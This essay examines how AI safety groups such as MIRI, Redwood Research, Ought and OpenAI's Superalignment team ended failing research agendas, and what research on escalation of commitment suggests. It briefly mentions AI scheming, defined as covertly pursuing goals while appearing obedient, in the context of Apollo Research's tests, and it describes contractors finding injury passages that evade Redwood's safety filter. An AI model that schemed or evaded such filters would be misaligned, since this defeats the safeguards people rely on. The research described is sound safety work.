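# Designing AI safety organizations that can abandon a failing research agenda

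## What a research agenda is and how one can fail

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems, especially future, more capable ones, from doing large unintended harm. They work at AI companies, universities, government institutes and small nonprofits. Much of their work belongs to a research agenda, which is a set of projects, often spanning several years and papers, that share one bet about how to make AI safer. That bet can turn out to be bad. How a group arranges its tests, deadlines and money partly determines whether it notices this and whether it can then stop.

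### Agendas, projects, teams and organizations

The most complete public survey of these agendas is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series. It describes an agenda as "an abstraction spanning multiple papers and organisations". Work may belong to the same agenda because it shares methods, aims, or leaders. Some agendas are tightly run, such as the "circuits" work at the AI company Anthropic, which traces the computations inside a neural network. Others have no leader, such as "iterative alignment", in which more than 500 people do the everyday work of nudging a model's outputs in a better direction. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the team assigned about 70 agendas among its members and had to divide and merge many of the agendas along the way.

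The debate agenda, for example, rests on the bet that, in the limit, it is easier to argue convincingly for a true claim than for a false one. If so, a human who watches two AI systems argue could supervise systems that know more than the human does. A project is one bounded piece of work inside the agenda, such as the debate procedure that Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving published in 2025 as *Prover-Estimator Debate*. A team is a set of colleagues who plan their work together, such as the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, which works on debate. The institute is the organization, and it employs both that team and people who test models for dangerous capabilities and have no stake in debate.

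These four can end separately. A debate procedure can fail while the agenda moves on to another procedure. A team can give up debate and keep every member, and if the institute closed, researchers at Google DeepMind could continue the same agenda. In a very small group, the four are effectively one. If three people share one agenda and one grant, deciding to drop the agenda also means deciding whether the organization should exist.

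### Four reasons an agenda ends

A research agenda sometimes fails because its central idea is wrong. Debate would fail this way if experiments showed that strong debaters persuade judges of false answers as often as true ones, and that no change to the rules helped.

A sound idea can also take too long to develop. A mathematical theory of aligned agents that needs twenty years is of little use if the systems it is meant for arrive in five. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had worked on such theory since the 2000s, gave a similar reason for turning to advocacy in 2024.

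An agenda can become unnecessary if someone else solves the problem, or if AI developers change their methods so that the problem no longer arises in that form. *Retrospective*, by the founder of a small alignment startup, attributes the startup's failure to rapid advances in large language models and the ordinary difficulties of startups. This was a company more than an agenda, but the mechanism is the same, and the mixture of causes is typical. Research on the internals of neural networks faces a similar threat. One of the smaller agendas in the review is motivated by the concern that later AI may run on a different computational substrate, in which case today's tools for reading and steering models would not transfer.

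Finally, a sponsor may withdraw for reasons unrelated to the results. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, stopped funding a handful of research and charity areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It said that working in so many areas had overstretched its leaders, and it told the affected grantees that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". The topics it declined to fund included research on whether digital minds could have moral status, which it was open to funding again by October 2025. OpenAI's disbanding of its Superalignment team in 2024 may be another example.

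Only the first three of these reasons are scientific judgments. Evidence can support or undermine the claim that the idea is false, that the work will finish too late, or that the need has gone, and an outsider could check it. A sponsor's exit is evidence about the sponsor's budget and attention. If a sponsor leaves because the results are poor, the poor results count against the agenda, and the lost grant adds no further evidence. Groups that treat funding decisions as scientific judgments will assume that losing a grant refutes their agenda or, more appealingly, that keeping one confirms it.

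Unlike the other scientific verdicts, "too slow" depends partly on a forecast about the rest of the world. Two groups can agree completely about an agenda's progress and still disagree about whether to drop it, if one expects transformative AI in three years and the other in fifteen.

### False continuation and false stop

A group that reviews an agenda can err by keeping one that will not succeed (a false continuation) or by dropping one that would have succeeded (a false stop).

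Measures that reduce the chance of approving a bad project tend to raise the chance of rejecting a good one, and vice versa. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz gave a simple proof in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). Suppose two fallible judges independently approve a good project with probability *p₁* and a bad one with a lower probability *p₂*. If one approval is enough, a good project gets through with probability *p₁*(2 − *p₁*) and a bad one with probability *p₂*(2 − *p₂*). If both judges must approve, the probabilities fall to *p₁*² and *p₂*².

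Now let the project be an agenda up for renewal, and let each reviewer vote to keep 80% of good agendas and 30% of bad ones. (The percentages are invented for illustration.)

| Rule for keeping the agenda | False continuation: bad agendas kept | False stop: good agendas dropped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 30% | 20% |
| Either of two reviewers can keep it | 51% | 4% |
| Both reviewers must want to keep it | 9% | 36% |

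The reviewers are equally good in every row. Only the rule differs, and changing it reduces errors in one column but increases them in the other. *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by Sah and Stiglitz, draws the same contrast between whole economies. More bad projects go ahead when any of many people can approve them, while more good projects are rejected when a proposal must pass every level of a hierarchy.

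The better rule depends on how common good agendas are and how much harm each error does. With these numbers, if good and bad agendas are equally common, the lenient rule is better when a good agenda is worth more than about 1.3 times what a bad one wastes. If only one agenda in ten is good, that threshold rises to about 12 times. Someone who believes in long shots may well think a successful safety agenda is worth far more than that, which is one respectable reason for patience.

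Better evidence avoids the trade-off by lowering both error rates. If each reviewer keeps 90% of good agendas and only 20% of bad ones, the strict rule yields 4% false continuations and 19% false stops. The arithmetic also assumes that the reviewers err independently. In a small field, where they have read the same posts and trained under the same people, a second opinion helps less than the table implies.

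False continuation is also easier to see than a false stop. It leaves years of salaries and papers that someone can later add up, while a false stop usually leaves no evidence because the work that would have succeeded was never done. If other groups continue the agenda, their success can expose the mistake, but this is less likely when only three people were working on it.

### Why the verdict is hard in AI safety

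Other research fields face the same two errors, but AI safety has unusually weak evidence for telling them apart. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the lack of stable scientific consensus in its field to the pace of technological change.

Much of the trouble is that the AI systems of most concern do not exist yet. Researchers experiment on current models and extrapolate to more capable ones, which can make a method look better or worse than it will prove to be. A safeguard may hold against a model too weak to attack it but fail against a stronger one. A method that works poorly today may work better as models improve. Written rules of conduct for an AI system, for example, become more useful as models get better at following instructions. Even short extrapolations can be unreliable. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals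 while appearing obedient. In a note included in Arb Research's collection of 2025 results, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reported that the group's tests for the precursors of scheming had only limited power to predict how models did on its tests for scheming itself.

Success often has no ground truth either, meaning no independent record of the right answer against which to score a method. To measure the accuracy of a lie detector for AI models, for example, a researcher needs examples in which the model is definitely lying. But a false statement may be strategic deception or something closer to a reflex, and a model playing the part of a liar may not intend to deceive anyone. Until researchers settle which cases count as lying, a poor score could reflect a bad detector or bad labels. Failure is easier to see when an agenda has a measurable goal. One goal of work on "heuristic explanations" is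 to predict a network's behavior from a formal account of its workings at least as accurately as running the network on many samples would.

Arb Research estimates the size of each agenda's staff in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one person. The table gives its estimates for seven agendas, along with the number of papers and posts it lists for each over roughly the year to November 2025.

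| Agenda | The bet, in brief | Full-time equivalents | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents can specify what an aligned AI would be | 3 | 6 |
| Human inductive biases | AI systems could learn trust and honesty as people do | 4 | 6 |
| Brainlike-AGI safety | The brain circuits behind social instincts offer a pattern for training AI | 1–5 | 6 |
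| Heuristic explanations | Formal explanations of a network can predict its rare, extreme behavior | 1–10 | 5 |
| Natural abstractions | A theory of concepts will let people inspect and redirect an AI's goals | 1–10 | 10 |
| Sparse coding | A network's internal activity breaks down into readable features | 50–100 | 44 |
| Reverse engineering | Researchers can recover the algorithms a network has learned | 100–200 | 33 |

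Small agendas are common. Of the roughly sixty agendas with a staffing estimate, about eighteen have an upper estimate of ten or fewer. Organizations are small too. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts 604 full-time equivalents across 67 active technical organizations, an average of nine each, and roughly two-thirds of the organizations have fewer than ten.

These numbers are all rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The figures in the growth analysis are what its author calls intuitive guesses, made after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The two counts also define the field differently, since iterative alignment alone would take up most of the 604. The numbers are still good enough to distinguish an agenda of three people from one of a hundred.

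An agenda with only three people is hard for a reviewer to judge. Slow progress might mean that the idea is bad or that too few people have worked on it, and six papers a year are seldom enough to tell which. Few outsiders know the material well enough to help. Arb Research found few technical critiques across the field, though it warns that its search probably missed many. David Matolcsi is the only critic it lists for either the learning-theoretic agenda or heuristic explanations. Sparse coding, by contrast, has dozens of researchers and enough independent groups to check and contradict one another.

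The last difficulty is that whether an agenda can finish in time depends on how fast AI progresses. In late 2025 the leaders of the large AI companies gave dates for the full automation of AI research that ranged from mid-2027 to 2035. A five-year agenda that began then would finish about three years after the earliest date but years before the latest. The agenda's own results cannot settle whether it will finish in time. A group therefore has to revisit its verdict on the agenda when its expectations about AI progress change, even if nothing has changed in its own work.

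### The decision as a loop

A group that correctly judges its agenda to be failing still has to complete a sequence of steps to drop it. The last step leads back to the first, because the people and money move to another agenda.

1. The group commits people and money to a bet, and this step breaks if nobody writes down what the bet predicts, since almost any later result will then seem compatible with it.
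2. It gathers evidence, which goes wrong when researchers measure what their method happens to do well, or count papers, instead of testing the bet.
3. Someone judges the evidence, and the judgment is unreliable if the only people who understand the work are those whose jobs depend on it.
4. Someone decides whether to continue, and here a group can stall for years with everyone privately doubtful and no person or date that forces an answer.
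5. The group moves its people and money, unless the grant pays only for the old agenda or the staff have nowhere else to go, in which case the decision stays on paper.

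## How AI safety agendas have ended, and what was said about it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, gave up one research agenda in 2020 and closed the team behind another in 2024. It explained both decisions in writing, which few safety groups have done. Outsiders know how agendas end mostly from MIRI and a few other groups that chose to discuss it, so the known cases overrepresent groups willing to be candid.

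### MIRI's 2017 research directions

Until 2017 MIRI's main agenda was agent foundations, a mathematical theory of systems that must reason about themselves and about a world they are part of. MIRI (2017) then announced that it was exploring new directions while continuing this work. A year later its executive director, Nate Soares, outlined the new directions in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). He wrote that the most ambitious aim was to find a replacement for gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks through many small corrections, that would be transparent and easy to align from the start. Researchers would write software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions about such systems.

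The work was supposed to produce what Soares called "deconfusion", the ability to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares warned that the software would not be sorting cat pictures anytime soon, and that for the moment people would have to recognize progress mainly from abstract arguments, with weak support from demonstrations. But he also wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Good engineers of many backgrounds could contribute to the new work, whereas MIRI had only known how to speed up its older research with an unusual kind of mathematician.

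MIRI kept most of its results private under a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", which required an explicit decision to release anything. One reason was safety, since an insight about how to direct AI systems might also help people build more powerful ones. Another was speed, because researchers had reported thinking more freely in private. Soares also listed the policy's drawbacks, including harder recruitment, less scientific feedback from outsiders, and fewer donations from people who could no longer judge the work. MIRI expected these drawbacks to be substantial but still expected the benefits to outweigh them.

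Two years in, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares in its December 2019 fundraiser as having "a sense of steady progress". Soares based this on feeling less confused each week, and on the researchers sometimes finding that one mathematical tool suited three problems that had looked unrelated. Soares was also disappointed that too much time had gone into repairing frameworks and that the exciting results had not come, but still expected some "reasonably soon". MIRI's research team was about to reach 20 people, and the organization planned to hire around ten more by the end of 2021 and to raise its spending from about $6 million in 2019 to about $6.8 million in 2020.

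This was weak evidence for enlarging a team by half. A researcher can feel less confused every week without getting any closer to solving the problem, and the forecast of exciting results included no date and no description of what would count. As MIRI pointed out, years often pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, but that also means a long period without results reveals little about the state of the agenda. Donors had little else to go on. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported a complaint that donors lacked the data to compare MIRI with other places to give.

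A year after the fundraiser, MIRI (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". Soares meant only that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left in the project to keep their main efforts there, partly because progress was slow. Soares argued that alignment research has a deadline, so a group whose work is going slowly enough does better to give up and start on something it has a real chance of finishing. He was unsure whether the work had gone slowly because MIRI had executed the idea badly, the domain was inherently difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed.

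Anyone else considering the same idea would want to know why it failed. If the theory is flawed, others should avoid it. If MIRI executed it badly, a better team could pick it up, and if the domain is merely hard, the idea may need more people or more years than MIRI had. Because MIRI had kept the technical work private, outsiders could not judge it for themselves. They learned that two senior people had lost hope, but they learned very little about alternatives to gradient descent.

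The 2017 directions had been MIRI's largest focus, but it ran many other research programs in parallel and published no breakdown of spending by project. It spent around $6 million in total in 2019 and later reported that its spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020. The directions therefore cost less than $14 million over those two years, and probably much less. MIRI blamed much of the 2020 overrun on the pandemic, which had forced it to relocate staff.

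Some of MIRI's research staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them, some moved to other experiments, and some stayed to try to rescue the 2017 directions. Soares still had some hope for the theory, but the rescue work took time away from looking for a better plan. MIRI therefore stopped the program only partially, and continued to give it small-scale support through 2021 and 2022.

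The pandemic may have contributed to MIRI's decision to leave its 2017 research directions. When MIRI's office became unavailable, many of the researchers moved together to quieter, more rural places. They reported shorter feedback cycles there, more experiments on questions that could change their minds, and more changes of direction as a result. MIRI called leaving the 2017 directions the biggest of these changes. Nobody ran a comparison, and the researchers may have been inclined to view their own move favorably, but their account is one of the few public hints about the timing of the decision.

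In the discussion under MIRI's 2025 fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee later called a many-person research push "absolutely the right bet", although it had resulted in essentially nothing. The comment dates the push to 2020 and 2021, so it may refer to something other than the 2017 directions. A failed bet can still have been worth making, but outsiders can't check whether this one was, because MIRI has not published how likely success seemed at the time.

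### The turn to policy and the end of Agent Foundations

MIRI had no replacement ready. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans and writing up its general views. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities. Its new goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI systems smarter than humans.

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI attributed the change to two shifts in its expectations. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public and policymakers had also taken arguments about human extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. In the fall of 2023, a poll of most of its researchers gave a median of 9 years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas.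 The mean was 14.6 years and one respondent said 52, so even colleagues could disagree about whether slow theoretical research would finish in time.

In a footnote to the update, a colleague who signed as Lisa disagreed about what MIRI should do next, without disputing how slowly alignment research was going. Lisa agreed that MIRI could contribute through communications and policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater comparative advantage over the medium and long term. Lisa wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and to draw on its experience with agent foundations to work on technical questions behind safety standards.

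Around this time MIRI also closed a smaller effort, the Visible Thoughts Project, which had offered a bounty of more than $1 million for a data set of stories annotated with the reasoning behind them. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one hope was that the bounty would attract somebody able to build an organization around the task, which would spare MIRI's overstretched leaders. That did not happen, and machine learning had changed enough that a data set that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later. The notice is only a few sentences long, but a group planning a similar bounty could learn from it because it gives the hope, the outcome and the reason for stopping.

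In June 2024 MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, the last to go, would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024). Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it at MIRI, but both had become steadily more pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that used MIRI's legal and financial structure but raised its own restricted funds. They decided that a clean break made more sense, and they praised the team for "some stellar work".

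Some readers found it odd that MIRI would stop supporting agent foundations while campaigning for a pause in AI development, since a pause is useful largely because it gives researchers time for this sort of theory. In the comments on MIRI's (2024) newsletter, someone at MIRI replied that its leadership lacked "enough aggregate hope" in the work to keep supporting it, though the commenter thought it was good that it existed. So MIRI stopped funding the agenda without calling it false.

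Abram Demski, a member of the team, gave another account that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). Demski wrote that much of the first half of the year had gone into the decision process, and later into grant applications and job hunting. Demski had been out of work for more than a month and had no funding secured. Several people inside and outside MIRI had nevertheless advised Demski to continue roughly the same research, and Demski intended to do so without the team or a host organization.

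The team struggled to find a new home. One commenter on the newsletter had drafted an open letter against the closure, but dropped it after talking to the team and deciding that an independent institution would suit the work better than an organization that had no hope for it. A small organization called AFFINE applied for money on behalf of several former members but raised relatively little, and the researchers were still mostly applying individually.

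Demski also disagreed with MIRI about secrecy. Private research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and Demski's impression was that this slows it down significantly. In 2018, Soares had predicted that secrecy would speed up MIRI's research significantly. Neither had a comparison group, so although progress was slower than Soares expected, it might have been even slower if the research had been public.

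### Redwood Research and the injury filter

At least two people who worked at MIRI around the end of the 2017 directions were soon involved in a different failure. Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on MIRI's main project, and Seraphina Nix, one of the new hires announced in the 2019 fundraiser, both went on to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that started empirical safety work in 2021. Its first project used adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs on which a model fails, and researchers then train the model on those failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues applied it to a filter that checks a language model's continuations of fan fiction and is supposed to block any in which someone gets hurt. Contractors looked for injuries that the filter missed, using software that suggested changes of wording.

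Redwood had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, but the result fell well short. The filter failed even on randomly sampled text, and adversarial training did not lower that failure rate. In about 40 minutes, a Redwood researcher produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, which the filter gave a 0.1% probability of describing an injury.

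Redwood's first public account made the project sound more successful than it was. Readers objected, and in September 2022 the group published a correction that called its earlier tone too positive. It also listed things to do differently:

- The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as an indirect reference to a throat slit the day before. Redwood should have rewarded them for finding flagrant ones.
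- The team had updated the model only once while the contractors were using the final tools. More rounds would have forced them to find new lines of attack.
- The filter could fail simply because it misunderstood a story. In a better task, a model could do harm only by being competent, so that a failure would be informative about alignment and not just reading comprehension.

Redwood did not think it had shown that adversarial training fails, because so many of its own choices could explain the result. The correction ended one project, but Redwood continued the agenda somewhat longer with simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically. It stopped those too after several months of slow progress.

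Some years later, Shlegeris and Greenblatt judged the project more harshly in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Shlegeris thought it had gone "kind of surprisingly badly". At first everyone at Redwood worked on it, perhaps six people and then more, and after six months the team shrank to four. Shlegeris would now start with a month-long project that produces something tangible, assuming that a group's first paper of a new kind will probably be poor. In late 2021, Redwood had judged that the work was going well and split its staff between adversarial training and interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Shlegeris now considers that judgment premature.

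Shlegeris also explained why the first account was so upbeat. Redwood was competing with Anthropic for recruits and wanted to be the place safety researchers would naturally go, so its leaders felt pressure to make it look strong. Shlegeris regrets giving in to that pressure and thinks a reputation for strict accuracy would have attracted the right people anyway. That may be true, but the advice is easier to give now that Shlegeris no longer has to compete for those recruits.

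### Ought and OpenAI

Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit, pursued factored cognition, which splits a hard question into pieces small enough that a person or an AI system can answer each one without seeing the rest. If this worked, people could check the reasoning of AI systems on questions too large for any one person to judge. Ought first tested the method with human participants. In one experiment, they judged arguments about movie reviews, each seeing only a single step of an argument. They caught some of the bad arguments but disagreed with one another so often that Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps.

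Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and began building Elicit, a tool that uses language models to help with research and forecasting. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. One explanation for the switch to Elicit is that the experiments were disappointing. The other is that language models had become good enough to do the small pieces of work themselves, which made using human participants, a slow and expensive process, look unnecessary. Ought kept the idea of breaking up tasks and built it into the product, so it is fair to call this a change of method. Someone who thinks a commercial research assistant does little for AI safety could equally say that Ought dropped its safety agenda in 2019 and replaced it with a product.

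OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted only ten months. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. According to MIRI's newsletter, Leike complained that the team had been short of computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI presented the change as a way to spread the work across its research groups.

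These accounts conflict about OpenAI's priorities, but neither contains a finding that the research had failed. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks to lead work on much the same problems, which suggests he did not think the agenda had been refuted.

OpenAI has since closed two more teams. AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI, ended in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left for independent work. Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's stated mission inside and outside the company, lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. Neither team had its own research agenda, so their closures are not evidence about how research agendas fail.

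### Which endings were verdicts on the research

| What ended | Who decided | Evidence given | Duration | What became public | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 directions | Senior researchers who had started them | Slow progress against a deadline | About 3 years | The verdict and the reasons, without the technical work | Some left, some attempted a rescue, some changed topic |
| MIRI's Agent Foundations team | MIRI's leaders | Doubt that results would come in time | About 11 years | Many papers, a short notice, Demski's account | Left to work independently, with funding uncertain |
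| Redwood's adversarial training | Redwood's leaders and researchers | The filter still failed, and simpler tasks went slowly | 1 to 2 years | A paper, a correction, a later interview | Many had already moved to interpretability |
| Ought's experiments with people | Ought | Participants disagreed, and language models improved | About 2 years | Reports on the experiments | Many turned to building Elicit |
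| OpenAI's Superalignment team | OpenAI, after both leaders resigned | None about the research | 10 months of a planned 4 years | Papers and public resignation statements | Some moved to other teams, some left |

Redwood's case comes closest to an ordinary scientific verdict. The group missed a measurable goal and said which of its own choices might be to blame. MIRI's 2020 decision was also a verdict on research, but it rested on two people's judgment and left the cause open. The judgment on Agent Foundations was that the work would finish too late. Demski and others evidently did not accept this as a reason to stop, and the MIRI employee who defended the research push in 2025 described the team as "a slam dunk at the time". These opinions are compatible, because an agenda can produce influential papers for a decade and still be too slow for its purpose.

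Superalignment is the only one of the five that clearly ended for reasons other than a judgment about its research. It was also the only one with a public deadline, but the deadline played no part in its ending. None of the other four groups seems to have published in advance what result would make it stop. Each stopped when its leaders lost confidence, as MIRI's did in its 2017 directions within a year of a plan to expand the team by half.

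Most of the people who ended the work had also started or sponsored it. This is somewhat encouraging, because it shows that founders can drop their own ideas. But outsiders hear about the founders who did. Founders who should have stopped but haven't will say they are making steady progress, and in some cases that will be true.

### Agendas that end in silence

The 2023 edition of the *Shallow review* said that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why". The edition two years later covered dozens of agendas but listed almost nothing under "Graveyard", its heading for dead ones. It is much more likely that researchers abandon safety agendas without announcing it than that they hardly ever abandon them, because the field is young and many of its agendas are speculative.

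Redwood, which was frank about its first project, also provides an example of a quieter ending. Ryan Greenblatt spent part of 2022 trying to work out how small language models, with two to four layers, decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". The models used many minor rules that adjusted one another, and Greenblatt found no simple way to describe them. Meanwhile, Redwood had developed a way to score how well an explanation accounts for a model's behavior. When Redwood scored explanations that other researchers had published, the results were unimpressive.

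By the end of that year Shlegeris doubted that this kind of interpretability deserved much of Redwood's effort. His doubts became acute during a week's break in a bootcamp Redwood was running to train people in it. Both now think that Redwood should not have done interpretability at all.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt published the scoring method but not most of the work on "is" and "was". That work concerned small models and might not apply to large ones. But reverse engineering neural networks is one of the field's larger agendas, and a detailed account of someone trying hard and getting stuck would have helped people decide whether to join it. Greenblatt complains that researchers tend to pick behavior that is easy to explain and then report the part they managed to explain, a bias that unpublished failures make worse.

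A hypothetical example illustrates the case for publishing an account of a failed agenda. Suppose that two researchers would need a month to write the account, and that without it a group of three would spend six months repeating the failure. Writing it takes two person-months and could save eighteen, so it is worthwhile for the field if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that such a group exists, reads the account and believes it. But the group that writes it spends the two person-months and saves none of the eighteen, so it will not write the account if it considers only its own interests.

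Even good work can have a low chance of influencing later work. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, whether Redwood's paper had helped with the company's later filters against misuse, which tackled a very similar problem. Perez said it had not, or not much. Shlegeris was asking about the paper's techniques, and people may have learned other things from the correction. Still, one of the better-documented failures in the field seems to have had little influence on the people best placed to use it.

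Groups also worry that candor will reduce their income. MIRI's experience is mildly reassuring. In December 2020 it announced that its main project had largely failed, and it later reported receiving major support in both 2020 and 2021. Its yearly spending stayed at or above $5.4 million through 2023, and MIRI (2024) expected to hold $16 million at the end of 2024, enough for about two years. It had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019.

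MIRI, however, was in an unusually good position to admit failure. In 2020 it had already received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from others, and it told its supporters that it would make its case to them once its plans were firmer. A three-person group with one grant up for renewal would be making the same admission to its only funder. It may also fear that recruits who read the admission will choose a rival that has published only successes. Redwood's leaders felt some of that pressure even though they had several million dollars in funding.

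Keeping research private also hurts an organization with its funders, though later. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review MIRI's technical papers, but outsiders can't review work that is never shared with them. In the 2025 fundraiser discussion, a commenter asked MIRI which past projects had failed, what they had cost, and what they implied about its ability to carry out future ones. An employee replied that MIRI mainly seeks donors who will fund a range of odd experiments without a full justification for each, and that people who want measurable results should give it less.

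The employee said that projects need an owner with a clear vision and that small, clear projects work out more often than large, vague ones, then apologized that this was "sort of useless". These lessons would probably be of little use to a donor deciding whether to fund MIRI's next large project. To give better answers, the employee would have needed records, made at the time, of what each project was for and why it stopped.

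A group that keeps dangerous ideas secret can still announce a failure, give its reasons and admit what it does not know, as MIRI did in 2020 without releasing any technical detail. Other organizations have gone further. Google DeepMind published the results behind its 2025 decision to put less work into sparse autoencoders, and ARIA, a British public research funder, explained why it had cancelled a phase of its safety program. A short notice can give readers much of what they need if it covers what the group bet on, what it tried, which explanation of the failure it finds most likely, and what would make it try again. Redwood's correction covers nearly all of these points, and MIRI's 2020 statement covers perhaps half. MIRI's notice about Agent Foundations, which followed eleven years of work, is three short paragraphs long.

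## Why groups keep working on agendas that are not delivering

MIRI planned to enlarge its research team a year before it gave up its main project. The plan may have been a sensible bet on slow work, or it may have been escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a course of action after bad results because of what one has already put in. Outsiders can't easily tell which it was, and psychologists who study escalation in the laboratory have had similar difficulty telling the two apart.

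### Staw's experiment and its replications

Barry Staw published the standard experiment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). About 240 students played an executive at a struggling company with two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. Half of them chose which division should receive an extra $10 million for research and development. The others read that someone else had already chosen. Every student then saw new sales and earnings figures from five years later. For a random half of the students, the chosen division had returned to profit while the other sank further, and for the rest the results were reversed. Each student then divided another $20 million between the divisions in any proportion.

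*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) if it had done badly, but only 46.0% (about $9.2 million) if it had done well. Students who had inherited the choice gave far less to a failing division. Staw explained this as self-justification, in which someone responsible for a bad decision can avoid admitting it by spending more until the decision succeeds.

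Staw's result has been hard to repeat. Armstrong and colleagues used his case materials but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. They ran seven comparisons with 365 students, all of whom had made the first choice themselves. On average, the students reinvested 54.1% after bad results and about 55% after good ones. Only two of the seven comparisons went in the same direction as Staw's result, neither significantly, and in both the students had seen five quarters of results instead of five years.

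Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Economics and Business Review*, translated Staw's scenario into Polish and gave it to another 365 people. The participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. This version left out a step in which Staw's students who had made the first choice briefly wrote down their reasons. If writing down reasons helps commit people, researchers may be more prone to escalation than this replication suggests, because they defend their agendas in grant applications and strategy posts. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

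The effect of being responsible for earlier decisions is clearer in some experiments with real money. In the first of three experiments in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), 51 people each played 100 rounds of simplified poker against a computer for a bonus of up to €7.80. They could pay to reveal another card or quit the round and keep their remaining points. In half of the rounds, the computer placed the opening bets for them. After allowing for the odds of losing, players were more likely to keep betting if they had made the earlier bets themselves. The later experiments found the same difference even when the computer's bets had been the best available, so the quality of the earlier bets could not explain it.

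The poker players who had not placed the earlier bets were more likely to make the opposite error, abandoning a hand worth playing. Replacing the person who made the earlier decisions with someone uninvolved may therefore lead a group to continue fewer failing agendas but also to stop more good ones. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) found that people in an experiment reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves.

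Staw's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how strongly a typical research leader will escalate commitment. There is better evidence for the broader idea that making a decision can distort how people later judge it.

### Which causes held up

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 160 studies of escalation, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. It found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time, but the evidence on why they do so was less consistent.

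People may also stick with a failing choice because they still prefer it, not because they need to justify having made it. A student who picks the consumer division presumably preferred it, and may still prefer it after five bad years. Staw's students who inherited a choice would often have preferred the other division from the start. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured these preferences in 2009 and found that they fully accounted for the effect of responsibility. Sleesman and colleagues found only a small effect of preference across studies, which they considered too weak to explain the effect of responsibility. But they also found no difference between studies in which participants actually made the first decision and studies that merely assigned it to them. This weakens the case for self-justification, because people should find it harder to disown a decision they made than one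 an experimenter gave them.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A new leader may see the agenda more clearly if researchers persist to protect a decision they made. But if they persist because they always liked the idea, a new leader helps only if they don't share that preference. Safety agendas attract people who find the idea convincing, so a successor from inside the team may be just as reluctant to stop as the founder.

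### Investors and drug companies

Organizations do not always correct for their members' attachments, even when they have regular chances and good reasons to do so. Venture capital firms pay start-ups in rounds, and each round is a chance to stop. *Throwing good money after bad* (Guler, 2007) found that the firms became less likely to end an investment for poor performance as the rounds went on, even though expected returns fell. These were experienced investors who faced competition and profited from good decisions. Guler attributed much of their reluctance to politics within firms and pressures from outside them. An investor who proposes ending a deal may have to admit defeat in front of colleagues who backed it.

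The poker players, by contrast, quit more often in the later stages of a round. This is partly because the price of each new card doubled, but they also played alone and had no colleagues to face.

Investors may even keep funding a company when they know the new money is badly spent, because stopping could hurt their reputation with founders. *Sunk Costs*, written by a venture investor, describes a firm that tries to consider only the return on new money. Yet the firm had given every one of its seed investments, the small early bets on new companies, at least one further round, and a few of those rounds were marginal or simply bad. The investor explains that a firm that backs only one in ten of its seed companies again will become known for it, and good founders may go elsewhere.

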